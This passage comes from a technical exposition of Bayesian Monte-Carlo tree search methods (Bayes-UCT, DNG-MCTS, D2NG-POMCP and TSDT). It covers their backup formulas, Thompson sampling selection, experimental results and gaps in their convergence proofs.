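Φ(α) is the probability that A is better than B, so Thompson sampling would follow A with the same probability, 31%. In the formula for the mean, the first two terms weight each action's mean by its probability of being the better one. The third term adds 3.6 because the larger value tends to lie above its own mean.

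If an opponent chose between the same two actions, the planner would need the minimum, which equals −max(−x₁, −x₂). The minimum has a mean of about 13.0 and a standard deviation of about 7.5.

When a node has more than two children, the planner combines two of them, treats the result as a Gaussian, and combines that with the next child. Adding a third action with value 18 ± 5 would raise the parent's value from 22.0 ± 4.4 to about 23.2 ± 3.9. With lookup tables for the normal functions, each combination takes about a dozen arithmetic operations.

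### Why the mean exceeds 20

The usual backup sets the parent's value to the average of its children's values, weighted by visits (*Bayesian optimization for backpropagation in Monte-Carlo tree search*, 2020). In the example, one visit to each action gives 17.5, and four visits to B and one to A give 19. No choice of weights can give more than 20, but a planner can expect 20 by always choosing B, and more if it first finds out whether A is better.

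Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, illustrate this with two rooms, one containing two boxes of money and the other five. The amounts all come from the same distribution, and the player may open one box in one room. The rooms are equally good if the player must choose blindly, but the room with five boxes is better if the player can look inside them after entering. For Gaussian amounts with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the best of two boxes holds 111 on average and the best of five 123.

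The mean of the maximum is thus the value for a planner that will resolve all its uncertainty before it has to choose. Sezener and Dayan proved that with limited further computation, the expected value lies between the largest mean and the mean of the maximum, here between 20 and 22.0. Using 22.0 overvalues uncertain branches when little search time remains. For this reason, Greshler and colleagues later had poor results when they used these backed-up distributions to choose the final action.

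### Bayes-UCT1 and Bayes-UCT2

Tesauro and colleagues tested two selection rules. At a node with N visits, whose child i has nᵢ visits, posterior mean μᵢ and posterior standard deviation σᵢ, the search follows the child with the highest score:

Bayes-UCT1: μᵢ + √(2 ln N / nᵢ)

Bayes-UCT2: μᵢ + √(2 ln N) · σᵢ

Bayes-UCT1 keeps the UCB1 bonus but replaces the average result with the posterior mean. Bayes-UCT2 also replaces 1/√nᵢ with the posterior standard deviation σᵢ. In a simple bandit the two quantities shrink at the same rate, but in a tree σᵢ also reflects how many children a node has and how uncertain each one is.

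After one visit to each action in the example, Bayes-UCT1 gives A and B equal bonuses and follows B. Bayes-UCT2 scores A at 15 + 1.18 × 10 = 26.8 and B at 20 + 1.18 × 2 = 22.4, so it follows A. Because σᵢ has the same units as the value, Bayes-UCT2 doesn't need a constant to scale the bonus to the rewards.

Both rules add bonuses instead of drawing samples, so each always chooses the same branch given the same distributions and visit counts, whereas Thompson sampling would follow A 31% of the time. Swapping the uncertainties of A and B leaves that 31% unchanged, but Bayes-UCT2 then scores A at 17.4 and B at 31.8, so it always follows B.

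Greshler and colleagues point out that, for Gaussian posteriors, Bayes-UCT2 compares all actions at the same percentile, which rises with the number of visits, from the 88th after two visits to about the 99.9th after a hundred. Keeping the backup but replacing the score with one random draw from each child's distribution gives Thompson sampling. Greshler and colleagues later justified this combination with a proof for independent leaf values.

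### Tests on bandit trees

The experiments used artificial game trees in which the planner and an opponent alternate moves, and the search had access to the whole tree from the start. Each leaf gave a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability, and 0 otherwise. Tesauro and colleagues drew these probabilities either uniformly between 0 and 1 or from a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Bayes-UCT assumed a uniform prior in both cases, so its prior was correct only in the first.

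Tesauro and colleagues had each algorithm recommend the root move with the highest estimated value and measured the simple regret, which is how much worse that move was than the best one. In the first comparison, each curve averaged one run on each of 3,000 random trees, and every algorithm searched the same trees. With two levels and five children per node, Bayes-UCT1 was slightly worse than UCT at first, for reasons they could not explain, but clearly better after about 50 trials. Bayes-UCT2 was better than Bayes-UCT1 throughout.

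The table gives the number of trials that UCT and the Gaussian version of Bayes-UCT2 needed to bring the average error down to 0.01:

| Levels | Children per node | UCT, uniform payoffs | Bayes-UCT2, uniform payoffs | UCT, Gaussian payoffs | Bayes-UCT2, Gaussian payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 480 | 290 | 1,990 | 1,240 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,390 | 830 | 10,650 | 4,310 |
| 2 | 20 | 13,390 | 3,090 | 49,210 | 15,650 |
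| 3 | 5 | 2,050 | 780 | 7,550 | 3,890 |
| 4 | 5 | 7,330 | 2,670 | 25,170 | 11,720 |
| 5 | 5 | over 1,000,000 | 8,330 | 78,890 | 33,900 |

The advantage of Bayes-UCT2 over UCT grows with both width and depth. With the wrong prior it is smaller, but still 1.6-fold to 3.1-fold. The factor of more than 100 at five levels is an outlier. UCT failed to converge on those trees in any feasible time, but on trees of the same shape with Gaussian payoffs it needed only 2.3 times as many trials as Bayes-UCT2.

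The largest gains, which Tesauro and colleagues put at more than a factor of ten, came in two-level trees whose nodes had different numbers of children, between 1 and 10 at the lower level. The backup formula helps explain this. With a uniform prior, an opponent's node with one leaf starts at a mean of 1/2, and one with ten leaves starts at 1/11. Before running any trials, Bayes-UCT therefore ranks root moves higher if they leave the opponent fewer options, while UCT has to estimate the difference by sampling.

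In the tree with two levels and five children per node, Bayes-UCT estimated the values of the root moves three to five times more accurately than UCT did. Tesauro and colleagues also built a hybrid that chose its samples by UCT but its final move by the Bayesian estimates. The hybrid did substantially worse than full Bayes-UCT, so part of the improvement came from using the posteriors to choose where to search.

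Sezener and Dayan later tested Bayes-UCT in trees with 128 leaves and random transitions, using the Bayesian rule in the top four levels and UCT below. When leaf values were uncorrelated, Bayes-UCT had lower simple regret than both UCT and a Thompson sampling search, and matched Sezener and Dayan's own method. In peg solitaire, a one-player board game, Thompson sampling did better than Bayes-UCT when the search budget was large.

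### Computing time

Calculating the distributions made each trial about seven or eight times slower. In the trees with two levels and 20 children per node, UCT ran 59,600 trials per second and Bayes-UCT2 ran 7,300. With uniform payoffs, UCT needs over four times as many trials as Bayes-UCT2 to reach an error of 0.01, but at those speeds it takes about 0.22 seconds and Bayes-UCT2 takes about 0.42.

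These trials involved almost no simulation. Tesauro and colleagues also calculated running times for playouts lasting 0.1 milliseconds, typical of Go on a 9 × 9 board. At that playout length, UCT takes about 1.6 seconds and Bayes-UCT2 about 0.7. For this tree shape, the two methods take the same time when a playout lasts about 0.02 milliseconds. Strong programs for the full 19 × 19 board needed 0.5 to 1 millisecond per playout, so the extra calculation would have added relatively little to their running time.

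### What the convergence proofs assume

Tesauro and colleagues sketched two convergence proofs. Both apply to a fixed, finite tree whose leaves return a reward of 0 or 1, each with nonzero probability. The prior must give positive density to every possible reward probability and have bounded derivatives, but it need not be correct. No two sibling nodes may have the same value under optimal play.

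The off-policy theorem holds for any way of choosing samples, including uniformly at random, as long as the number of trials at every leaf grows without limit. Each leaf's posterior then converges to the true payoff probability. Once all of a node's children have converged to their correct values, the distribution of their maximum or minimum does too, and so on up to the root. UCT lacks this property because its averages become correct only if nearly all trials follow the best moves. Tesauro and colleagues expected off-policy convergence to help with massively parallel searches, where it is difficult to concentrate trials on the best moves.

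The on-policy theorem shows that Bayes-UCT2 itself samples every leaf often enough. If the search stopped visiting one child but kept visiting its siblings indefinitely, that child's standard deviation would stay above zero while the factor √(2 ln N) kept growing, so its score would eventually exceed its siblings' scores.

Both results are asymptotic and give neither a rate of convergence nor a bound on regret after a given number of trials. They hold even with the Gaussian approximation, because its error vanishes as the children's variances shrink to zero. They also don't require the siblings' values to be independent, because correlations don't affect the maximum once every value is known exactly. With a limited number of trials, both the approximation and the independence assumption matter.

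### Correlated siblings and errors in shape

Sibling positions in a real game are usually similar, so an error in one estimate tends to appear in the others. Suppose five siblings each have the value 0.5 ± 0.1. If these values are independent, their maximum is about 0.62 ± 0.07. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, it is only about 0.54 ± 0.10. A planner that wrongly assumes independence therefore makes the parent's value too high and too certain, and passes the error up the tree.

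Clark's formulas can include correlations, but the programmer has to supply them. Tesauro and colleagues knew of no method for estimating them automatically in a given game position. In Go they tried crude models, such as a single correlation coefficient for all positions, and found no advantage over UCT. The large gains on bandit trees thus came from problems built to satisfy the independence assumption.

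The Gaussian approximation introduces a different error. For two Gaussian children, the formulas give the exact mean and variance of the maximum, but its true distribution is not Gaussian. In the example with 15 ± 10 and 20 ± 2, the approximation gives the parent a 13% chance of being worth less than 17, instead of the true 4%. It also lowers the chance of a value above 30 from about 7% to 4%. One level higher, the formulas use this Gaussian as if it were exact, so the next mean and variance are slightly wrong too.

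In trees with two levels, the Gaussian version had lower errors than the nearly exact numerical one. Its means differed from the numerical means by about 0.01 or less, but its standard deviations were too large for skewed distributions near 0 or 1. Tesauro and colleagues thought these larger deviations might help by encouraging exploration. In trees with four levels, however, the Gaussian version did worse than the numerical one.

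The approximation is worst when two children have similar means and very different standard deviations. Bayes-UCT2 tends to correct this by sending more trials to the child with the larger standard deviation, which reduces that deviation.

### A correlated model for Go

Hennig, Stern and Graepel (2010), in *Coherent Inference on Optimal Play in Game Trees*, built the correlation between siblings into their model. Each position has a hidden score for how far ahead the planner is under random play. A child's score equals its parent's score plus a random Gaussian step with mean 0 and variance 1, and the planner wins if the score is positive at the end of the game. With a score of 2, the planner wins by random play with probability Φ(2/√36) ≈ 0.63 if 36 moves remain, and Φ(2/√4) ≈ 0.84 if only four remain.

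A win in a playout from one child raises the estimated scores of that child, its parent and, through the parent, its siblings. In UCT, the same win does not change the siblings' estimates.

The model also separates random play from best play. The value of a position under best play is its score plus the amount that good moves can still add or remove. The distribution of this amount depends only on the number of moves left and the number of options per move, so the program can calculate it before the search begins. For example, if the planner has the last move and five options, the best one adds about 1.16 to the score on average. For a tree as large as that of Go, the calculation took about two minutes. The program repeatedly took the maximum or minimum of Gaussians, as Bayes-UCT does, but included the correlations that come from the shared score.

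This method can also be used while the tree grows. When a position at the edge of the tree gains a child, the program removes the position's own earlier playout from the estimates. That playout passed through one of the position's children, so keeping it could count the same evidence twice.

To check the model, Hennig and colleagues followed one random game of 9 × 9 Go for 71 moves and ran 1,000 playouts from every legal move along the way. The scores of sibling positions were close to normally distributed, as the model assumes. With a smarter playout policy, extreme scores were more common, but the fit was still quite good. These results support the assumption that scores change smoothly, but they come from only one game.

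On artificial trees, Hennig and colleagues found that their algorithm was "rarely much better" at exploring than plain UCT, even though it modeled the values better. Its performance depended strongly on the selection rule. They listed Thompson sampling as one possible rule, but in their experiments they chose the child whose mean plus three standard deviations was highest. They intended the algorithm mainly to produce training data for programs that learn to evaluate positions.

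## DNG-MCTS and mixtures of Gaussians, 2013

Bayes-UCT gives every node a posterior but still selects branches by adding a bonus. Bai, Wu and Chen (2013), in *Bayesian Mixture Modeling and Inference based Thompson Sampling in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, replaced the bonus with Thompson sampling. They also dropped the max-backup of Tesauro and colleagues, which they considered too slow because it combines all of a node's children.

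DNG-MCTS (for Dirichlet-NormalGamma) is meant for problems in which an action can lead to several next states with unknown probabilities. It learns the value of a state from its returns, which are the total discounted rewards that simulated passes collect from that state onward.

### A model of returns

Bai and colleagues assumed that the returns from a state, under a fixed policy, follow a Gaussian distribution. The planner has to learn both the mean μ and the precision τ, which is 1 divided by the variance, whereas the Gaussian update described earlier treated the noise in a reward as known.

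The prior for the pair (μ, τ) is a NormalGamma distribution, which has four parameters, μ₀, λ, α and β:

τ ~ Gamma(α, β)

μ given τ ~ N(μ₀, 1/(λτ))

The first parameter, μ₀, is the estimate of the mean, and λ is the number of returns that estimate counts for. The expected precision is α/β, which counts for 2α returns. Averaging over the unknown precision gives μ a Student's t distribution with centre μ₀, scale √(β/(αλ)) and 2α degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles a Gaussian but has heavier tails.

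An action gives an immediate reward and then leads to one of several next states. Its return is therefore a mixture of Gaussians, one for each next state, weighted by the transition probabilities. The planner represents its uncertainty about these weights with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The distribution has one parameter for each next state. Bai and colleagues started each parameter at 0.01, and the planner adds 1 whenever the simulator moves to that state. If an action has led three times to one state and once to another, the parameters are 3.01 and 1.01, and the expected weights are about 0.75 and 0.25.

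### One update by hand

In all their experiments, Bai and colleagues gave every state the prior (μ₀, λ, α, β) = (0, 0.01, 1, 100). The expected precision of 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 in each return, and the prior mean of 0 has the weight of a hundredth of an observed return. The prior on μ has scale √(100/0.01) = 100, so half of all draws of μ from it fall within about 82 of zero.

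After a return r, the planner updates the parameters as follows:

new β = β + λ(r − μ₀)² / (2(λ + 1))

new μ₀ = (λμ₀ + r) / (λ + 1)

new α = α + 1/2

new λ = λ + 1

For a return of −30, this gives

β = 100 + 0.01 × 900 / 2.02 ≈ 104.46

μ₀ = −30 / 1.01 ≈ −29.70

with α = 1.5 and λ = 1.01. The scale falls from 100 to √(104.46 / (1.5 × 1.01)) ≈ 8.3. A single return thus moves the centre almost all the way to −30 and makes the posterior about twelve times narrower.

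A second return of −30 would reduce the scale to 5.1. A second return of −50 would move the centre to −39.8 and reduce the scale only to 7.2, because the difference between the two returns raises β to about 208. UCT's bonus would shrink by the same amount in both cases.

The width after one return comes almost entirely from the initial β of 100, since a single return contains almost no information about noise. A β of 100 suits problems whose costs run into the tens or hundreds. If returns lay between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same prior would give a scale of about 0.15 after 100 returns, three times the actual standard error of the average. Bai and colleagues warned that a very large β could slow convergence. The programmer therefore has to adjust the algorithm to the size of the rewards, as with UCT's exploration constant.

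### From draws to an action

At each node, the planner draws a set of transition weights w for every action and a mean μ for every possible next state. It combines them into a sampled value for the action:

Q̃(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ w(s′) μ(s′)

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor, and the sum runs over the next states s′. Suppose an action costs 1 and can lead to two states. If the planner draws weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and means of −30 and −50, then with γ = 0.95 the sampled value is −1 + 0.95 × (−24 − 10) = −33.3. The planner follows the action with the highest sampled value.

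Only the mixture's mean affects this choice. The amount of exploration depends on the width of the posteriors. If two actions have the same immediate reward, but one leads to a state with a single return of −30 and the other to a state still at its prior, the planner chooses the second about 60% of the time.

When the pass reaches a new state, the planner adds it to the tree and runs a rollout, a simulation under a default policy like a playout in a game. The return updates the earlier states on the path, but in the published pseudocode the new state keeps its prior until its second visit. When the search ends, the planner recommends the action with the highest value, which it calculates from the expected weights and the current μ₀ of each next state instead of sampling.

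Because λ starts at only 0.01, μ₀ is almost exactly the average of all returns recorded at a state. The averages in DNG-MCTS therefore drift as they do in UCT, and the algorithm also treats them as more certain with every visit.

### Are returns Gaussian?

Bai and colleagues justified the Gaussian model with the central limit theorem for Markov chains. Under a fixed policy, the states form a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. If the chain can reach every state from every other, the sum of many rewards along it is approximately Gaussian.

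This fits planning problems only loosely. With γ = 0.95 and independent rewards of equal variance, the first reward accounts for about 10% of the variance of the return, however long the horizon. The test problems also end when the agent reaches a goal, so the chain cannot return from the goal to the other states.

NeurIPS accepted the paper and published three anonymous reviews with the authors' reply. One reviewer found that the two assumptions contradict each other. The return from a state is the return from whichever action the policy picks there, so if that action's return is a mixture, the state's return must be a mixture too, and the number of components grows exponentially from the leaves to the root. For example, an action might lead with equal probability to states worth −30 and −60. With little noise, no return would fall near the average of −45, but the model would centre a single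 Gaussian there.

This error does little harm to Thompson sampling, because the planner samples mean returns rather than individual ones. An average of many independent returns is approximately Gaussian even when the returns are not, so the posterior over the mean still has roughly the right centre and width.

A more serious problem is that the central limit theorem assumes a fixed policy, while the search keeps changing its policy as it learns. Two reviewers raised this point, and one of them accepted the Gaussian model only at the edge of the tree, where rollouts follow a fixed policy. Bai and colleagues replied that the distribution is unknown before the policy converges and could be a mixture, but that a Gaussian is a reasonable approximation afterwards. They added that the model worked well in their experiments. But the planner uses its posteriors to decide where to search, so it needs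 them mainly before convergence.

### Canadian traveller, racetrack and sailing

In the Canadian traveller problem, a traveller tries to reach a destination at the lowest expected cost through a road network where snow has blocked some of the roads. The traveller knows the probability that each road is blocked, but can see only the roads at the current junction. In *High-Quality Policies for the Canadian Traveler's Problem*, Eyerich, Keller and Helmert (2010) developed several algorithms for the problem, including UCTB and UCTO, which are specialised versions of UCT.

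Bai and colleagues used ten networks with 20 junctions each. The planner's state includes what it knows about every road, so even the smallest of these problems has about 5 × 10²⁴ possible states. DNG-MCTS and UCT ran 10,000 passes before each decision. The rollouts either chose roads at random or followed an optimistic policy, which assumed that every unseen road was open. The UCT figures came from earlier experiments by Bonet and Geffner (2012), in *Action Selection for MDPs*. The table adds up the average costs on the ten networks:

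| Algorithm | Total cost |
|---|---|
| UCT, random rollouts | 2,014.4 |
| DNG-MCTS, random rollouts | 1,983.7 |
| UCTB | 1,858.9 |
| UCT, optimistic rollouts | 1,705.9 |
| DNG-MCTS, optimistic rollouts | 1,647.4 |
| UCTO | 1,553.6 |

Thompson sampling lowered the total cost by 1.5% with random rollouts and by 3.4% with optimistic ones. Changing the rollout policy had a much larger effect, lowering UCT's cost by 15%. UCTO, which exploits the structure of the problem, still had a 6% lower cost than the better version of DNG-MCTS.

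With random rollouts, DNG-MCTS had a lower cost than UCT on six of the ten networks, and its total cost was 30.7 lower, only about twice the combined margin of error. With optimistic rollouts, it had the lower cost on nine networks, and its total was 58.5 lower, nearly five times the margin. But 25.9 of that difference came from a single network, where its cost was 141.9 and UCT's was 167.8, so the improvement on a typical network was only a few percent.

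Bai and colleagues' table left out AOT, the heuristic search that Bonet and Geffner had proposed. On the first network, AOT's cost was 163.8, according to the slides for *Action Selection for MDPs*, while DNG-MCTS's was 177.1 and UCT's was 180.7. However, AOT had access to the true transition probabilities, while the other two had only a simulator.

The other two tests used random rollouts and a planning horizon of 100 steps. In the racetrack problem, which had 22,534 states in this test, a car accelerates towards a goal, and each acceleration fails with probability 0.1. In the sailing problem, which had 80,000 states, a boat crosses a 100 × 100 grid while the wind changes direction. In both problems, DNG-MCTS's average cost over 1,000 runs approached the optimum in fewer passes than UCT's.

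Each pass of DNG-MCTS took two to four times as long as a pass of UCT, mostly because of the random sampling. The 2013 paper compared the algorithms using the same number of passes, which favours DNG-MCTS unless the simulator itself is slow, as in three-dimensional physics.

It is also unclear what caused the improvement. One reviewer asked how much came from Thompson sampling and how much from the Dirichlet and NormalGamma model. Bai and colleagues did not answer this in their reply, and their published experiments compared only the complete algorithm with UCT. Testing a search that added an exploration bonus to the same posterior means would have helped separate the two effects. Another reviewer asked for comparisons with more advanced methods, including Bayes-UCT, but Bai and colleagues did not add them.

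### The argument from leaves to root

Bai and colleagues argued that DNG-MCTS finds the optimal policy if it can run forever. They began with Agrawal and Goyal's result for ordinary bandits, which implies that the probability of choosing the best arm tends to 1. At the lowest nodes of the tree, the rewards have fixed distributions, so Thompson sampling converges to the best actions there. Once those nodes have converged, the distribution of returns they pass up no longer changes, so the nodes one level higher become ordinary bandits too. The same reasoning then applies to each level up to the root.

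A reviewer did not accept this argument because they knew of no convergence guarantee for Thompson sampling on non-stationary bandits. The bandits above the lowest level are non-stationary because their returns depend on policies that are still changing. Bai and colleagues replied with a more detailed version of the same level-by-level argument, which appears almost unchanged in the published paper.

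The reply does not resolve the objection. At any finite time, the lower nodes still choose bad actions with positive probability, so the nodes above them never become the stationary bandits that the theorem requires. By the time the lower nodes have nearly converged, the upper nodes have also recorded many returns from the lower nodes' earlier, worse choices.

The argument is also circular, because a lower node can converge only if the search keeps visiting it. Those visits depend on the posteriors higher up, which rest partly on the lower node's poor early returns. A proof has to show that the search visits every node infinitely often before it can use the convergence of the lower nodes.

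Even at the lowest level, the cited theorem does not quite apply. Agrawal and Goyal analysed Beta posteriors and rewards between 0 and 1, while DNG-MCTS uses NormalGamma posteriors and does not limit rewards to that range. The difference can matter, because *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* proves that when both the mean and the variance are unknown, the Jeffreys prior, a standard uninformative prior, can make expected regret grow as a power of T instead of logarithmically. This happens because of rare runs with very high regret, in which the first few rewards of the best arm happen to be low and close together, and the planner becomes almost certain of a mean that is too low. The priors in that analysis all have β = 0. DNG-MCTS uses β = 100, so it cannot become certain so quickly, but the theorems do not establish whether its prior gives logarithmic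 regret.

### What a full proof would need

A proof would first have to show that the search tries every action at every node infinitely often. This seems achievable if rewards are bounded. While a state is not visited, its posterior stays fixed and gives some probability to arbitrarily high values. Its chance of producing the highest draw on each visit to its parent therefore does not shrink to zero.

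The next step would be to prove that the average return at each state converges to its optimal value. An ordinary law of large numbers is not enough, because the returns depend on the history of the search. Shah and colleagues had to handle the same kind of dependence for UCB selection. But if the fraction of passes with a bad choice further down the tree tends to zero, those passes eventually have no influence on the average. The Dirichlet weights must also converge to the true transition probabilities.

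Finally, the posteriors must become narrow around these correct averages. The best action then produces the highest draw with probability tending to 1, as the induction requires at the next level up. *Online Learning of Decision Trees with Thompson Sampling* (2024) contains a lemma of this form for a different search. If each child's posterior mean converges to the correct value and its standard deviation converges to zero as visits accumulate, that search chooses the best child with probability tending to 1.

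So Bai and colleagues' conclusion may well be correct, even though their argument leaves out the difficult steps. *Monte-Carlo tree search with uncertainty propagation via optimal transport* (2023) treats the convergence of DNG-MCTS as already shown but notes that there is no convergence rate.

The guarantee gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't rule out very long delays. In the earlier example with a Beta posterior, the better branch had only about a 0.2% chance of being chosen on each pass after 200 misleading results.

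### Hidden states: D2NG-POMCP

In a partially observable problem, the planner cannot see the true state. A robot might know its own position but not which of the rocks around it are valuable. The planner therefore uses a belief, which is a probability distribution over states given its history of actions and observations. POMCP, an extension of UCT by Silver and Veness (2010), builds a tree over these histories. It represents the belief at each history by sampled states, called particles, and starts each pass through the tree from one of the root's particles.

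Bai, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Thompson Sampling Based Monte-Carlo Planning in POMDPs*, replaced the selection rule of POMCP with Thompson sampling. Their algorithm, D2NG-POMCP, uses one Dirichlet distribution for the probabilities of the possible observations, instead of the next states, and a second for the immediate reward, which is now uncertain as well. For example, collecting a rock gives a reward of +10 if it is valuable and −10 if it is not. If the simulator has returned +10 three times and −10 once, the expected immediate reward is about 5.

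The NormalGamma posteriors now belong to pairs of a hidden state and a history. To value an action, the planner draws probabilities for the rewards and for the observations. For each possible observation, it then draws one mean for every particle at the resulting history and averages these means:

Q̃(h, a) = Σ w(r) r + γ Σ w(o) μ̄(h, a, o)

Here h is the history so far, r an immediate reward, o an observation, and μ̄ the average of the drawn means. The draws for different hidden states are independent, so their errors partly cancel in the average. The real errors probably cancel less, because the values of these states all depend on the same later choices. The planner may therefore underestimate the uncertainty in a history's value.

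Bai and colleagues also addressed the objection that a planner should minimize simple regret. They compared Thompson sampling with UCB1, uniform sampling and other rules on 10,000 random bandit problems with rewards of 0 or 1. Thompson sampling had lower simple regret, especially with many arms, where uniform sampling uses most of its trials on poor ones. They noted that how fast its simple regret falls was still an open question. The experiment supports Thompson sampling when trials are limited, but in theory uniform sampling still has the advantage when the number of trials is very large.

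RockSample is the problem with the robot and the rocks. In the table, the first number gives the side length of the map and the second the number of rocks. POMCP and D2NG-POMCP each had one second per action, and SARSOP, which knows the full model of the problem, had about 1,000 seconds of computation beforehand. The figures are average discounted rewards:

| Problem | States | POMCP | D2NG-POMCP | SARSOP |
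|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 | 12,544 | 20.71 | 20.87 | 21.39 |
| 11, 11 | 247,808 | 20.01 | 21.44 | 21.56 |
| 15, 15 | 7,372,800 | 15.32 | 20.20 | no result |

D2NG-POMCP's advantage over POMCP grows with problem size, but Bai and colleagues copied the POMCP figures from Silver and Veness's 2010 paper. One second of computing may have allowed more work in 2014 than in 2010, so the difference of almost 5 on the largest map might partly reflect faster hardware or different code. When Bai and colleagues ran both algorithms themselves, D2NG-POMCP improved faster per pass, but they described it as only competitive in time per action.

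They also concluded that D2NG-POMCP outperformed SARSOP and two other methods that use a full model. Their results do not support this for RockSample. On the smallest map, all three methods scored higher than D2NG-POMCP, and on the middle one SARSOP scored about the same.

The evidence from PocMan is stronger. In this partially observable version of Pac-Man, the agent has to eat food and avoid four ghosts with limited senses. D2NG-POMCP performed much better than POMCP with the same number of passes. It also performed much better with the same time per action, because Thompson sampling saved enough passes to make up for its slower calculations.

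### The 2018 journal version

The journal article *Posterior sampling for Monte Carlo planning under uncertainty* (Bai, Wu and Chen, 2018) covers both algorithms. Its convergence section repeats the leaf-to-root argument almost word for word and still relies on the Agrawal and Goyal result. It adds no lemma about unlimited visits, changing return distributions or the dependence between levels.

The article states a slightly different conclusion, that DNG-MCTS finds the optimal policy in the search tree "with respect to the default rollout policy". This claim is weaker if the tree stops growing before the end of the task. The search would then find the best actions within the tree assuming the agent follows the rollout policy afterwards, and a random rollout policy could make the wrong action look best. If the tree eventually covers the whole horizon, the qualification has little effect, because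 the effect of a single rollout from each new state on the long-run average vanishes. The new wording doesn't fill the gap in the proof in either case.

The article provides better evidence about computing time. On the racetrack, DNG-MCTS needed fewer passes than UCT, but the two performed similarly with the same time per action because each DNG-MCTS pass took longer. The earlier estimate of two to four times the computation had suggested this.

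A new test used a taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger on a grid. With only 100 passes per decision on a 5 × 5 grid, DNG-MCTS did much better than UCT, with an average reward of −3.1 against −23.1, but took about twice as long (214 milliseconds against 102). The best possible average was about 4.0. AOT and another method, both of which were given the transition probabilities, scored 3.8 and 3.7 in 41 and 65 milliseconds, so there was no reason to use DNG-MCTS or UCT when an exact model was available.

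*Adaptive Thompson Sampling Stacks for Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning* (2019) uses DNG-MCTS's NormalGamma posterior and Thompson sampling in a planner that chooses sequences of actions without storing a separate node for every state. Greshler and colleagues later tested DNG-MCTS in a maze, with a neural network supplying the value estimates. They found it no better than a standard neural tree search, and much worse when the search budget was small.

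## TSDT and a convergence proof for decision trees, 2024

The convergence argument for DNG-MCTS left out the steps that deal with changing values. In *Online Learning of Decision Trees with Thompson Sampling*, Chaouki, Read and Bifet noted the lack of a formal proof and gave one for a narrower planning problem, building decision trees. They called their algorithm Thompson Sampling Decision Trees (TSDT).

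### A search tree made of decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests on its attributes. Each test is a split, and each path ends at a leaf, which predicts a class. People can check a small decision tree by hand, which makes the method popular in fields such as medicine. But finding the best tree is NP-complete, so the usual algorithms are greedy and choose each split for its immediate benefit.

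Greedy methods have trouble when two splits help only in combination. Suppose every attribute is an independent coin flip, and the class is 1 when the first two attributes are equal and 0 otherwise. A split on any single attribute, relevant or not, leaves both classes equally common in each leaf. The useful splits therefore score no better than the others under a greedy criterion.

TSDT treats the construction as a planning problem. Each state is a decision tree, and the initial state is a tree with a single leaf. The planner can split a leaf on an attribute, which costs λ, or stop, which pays the tree's accuracy. The total reward for building a decision tree T is

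accuracy(T) − λ × (number of splits in T)

With λ = 0.05, the single leaf in the example has a total of 0.5. Splitting on the first attribute lowers the total to 0.45. Splitting one of the two new leaves on the second attribute raises accuracy to 0.75 and the total to 0.65, and splitting the other gives perfect accuracy and a total of 0.85. To reach the best tree, the planner has to make a first split that lowers the total.

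Each node of the search tree is a whole decision tree, and each branch either adds one split to that tree or stops. Below, "leaf" means a leaf of a decision tree, and a "finished tree" is a search node where the planner has stopped.

### The value of a finished tree

The data arrive as a stream of labelled examples. On each pass, TSDT descends the search tree by Thompson sampling until it chooses to stop, then uses a batch of new examples (100 in the experiments) to update its estimate of the resulting decision tree's accuracy. This evaluation replaces the random rollout of ordinary MCTS. The first time the search stops at a decision tree, TSDT also adds the decision trees one split larger to the search tree and estimates their accuracy from the same examples.

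For each new example that reaches a leaf, the program predicts the most common class among the leaf's earlier examples and checks the prediction. After S correct and F wrong predictions, the posterior for the leaf's accuracy is Beta(S+1, F+1). The program replaces it with a Gaussian with the same mean μ and variance σ², so that the accuracy of the whole tree is also Gaussian:

mean = Σ p̂(l) μ(l)

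variance = Σ p̂(l)² σ(l)²

Here p̂(l) is the estimated probability that an example reaches leaf l, and the sums run over all leaves.

Suppose a planner at the single-leaf tree compares two splits, A and B, that each produce two equally likely leaves with 50 predictions per leaf. The leaves have 40 and 30 correct predictions under A, and 35 and 33 under B. The estimated accuracy is 0.692 ± 0.044 for A and 0.673 ± 0.046 for B. Both splits cost λ, so cost does not affect the comparison. The draw for B exceeds the draw for A with probability Φ(−0.019/0.063) ≈ 0.38. If we ignore the option of stopping, TSDT follows B on about 38% of passes until new data change the posteriors.

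In practice, the variances shrank too fast, so Chaouki and colleagues raised them to the power 0.75. In this example, that roughly doubles both standard deviations and raises the probability of following B to 44%.

Simple proportions can give wrong estimates p̂(l), because many decision trees share the same leaves and the program pools their data. Suppose a split sends half of all examples to leaf a and half to leaf b. After two batches of 100 examples, each leaf has 100. Suppose the program also considers splitting b into c and d, but has recorded only the second batch for them, so they have 25 examples each. In the tree with leaves a, c and d, simple proportions would put the probability of a at 100/150 ≈ 0.67 instead of 0.5. TSDT avoids this by comparing only sibling leaves and multiplying the proportions along the path, which gives 100/200 = 0.5 for a and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for c.

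### Two backups

The value of an unfinished tree is the maximum of the value of stopping and the value of each possible split minus λ. The original TSDT approximates the distribution of this maximum with Clark's formulas, as Bayes-UCT does. This approximation is slow when there are many leaves and attributes, because there are then many possible splits. The result can also depend on the order in which the program combines their values.

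A faster version, Fast-TSDT, gives the parent the mean and variance of the option with the highest posterior mean. In the example with λ = 0.05, Clark's formulas applied to the two splits give the parent a value of 0.659 ± 0.037, while Fast-TSDT gives it A's value, 0.642 ± 0.044. Copying A's value ignores the chance that B is better, but the two backups agree once the posteriors are narrow. Chaouki and colleagues were surprised to find that Fast-TSDT also produced better decision trees.

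### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers both versions. As the number of passes grows without limit, the following hold almost surely, meaning with probability 1:

- The posterior mean at every search node converges to the node's optimal value.
- The posterior variance at every search node converges to zero.
- The probability of choosing the optimal action at every unfinished tree converges to 1.

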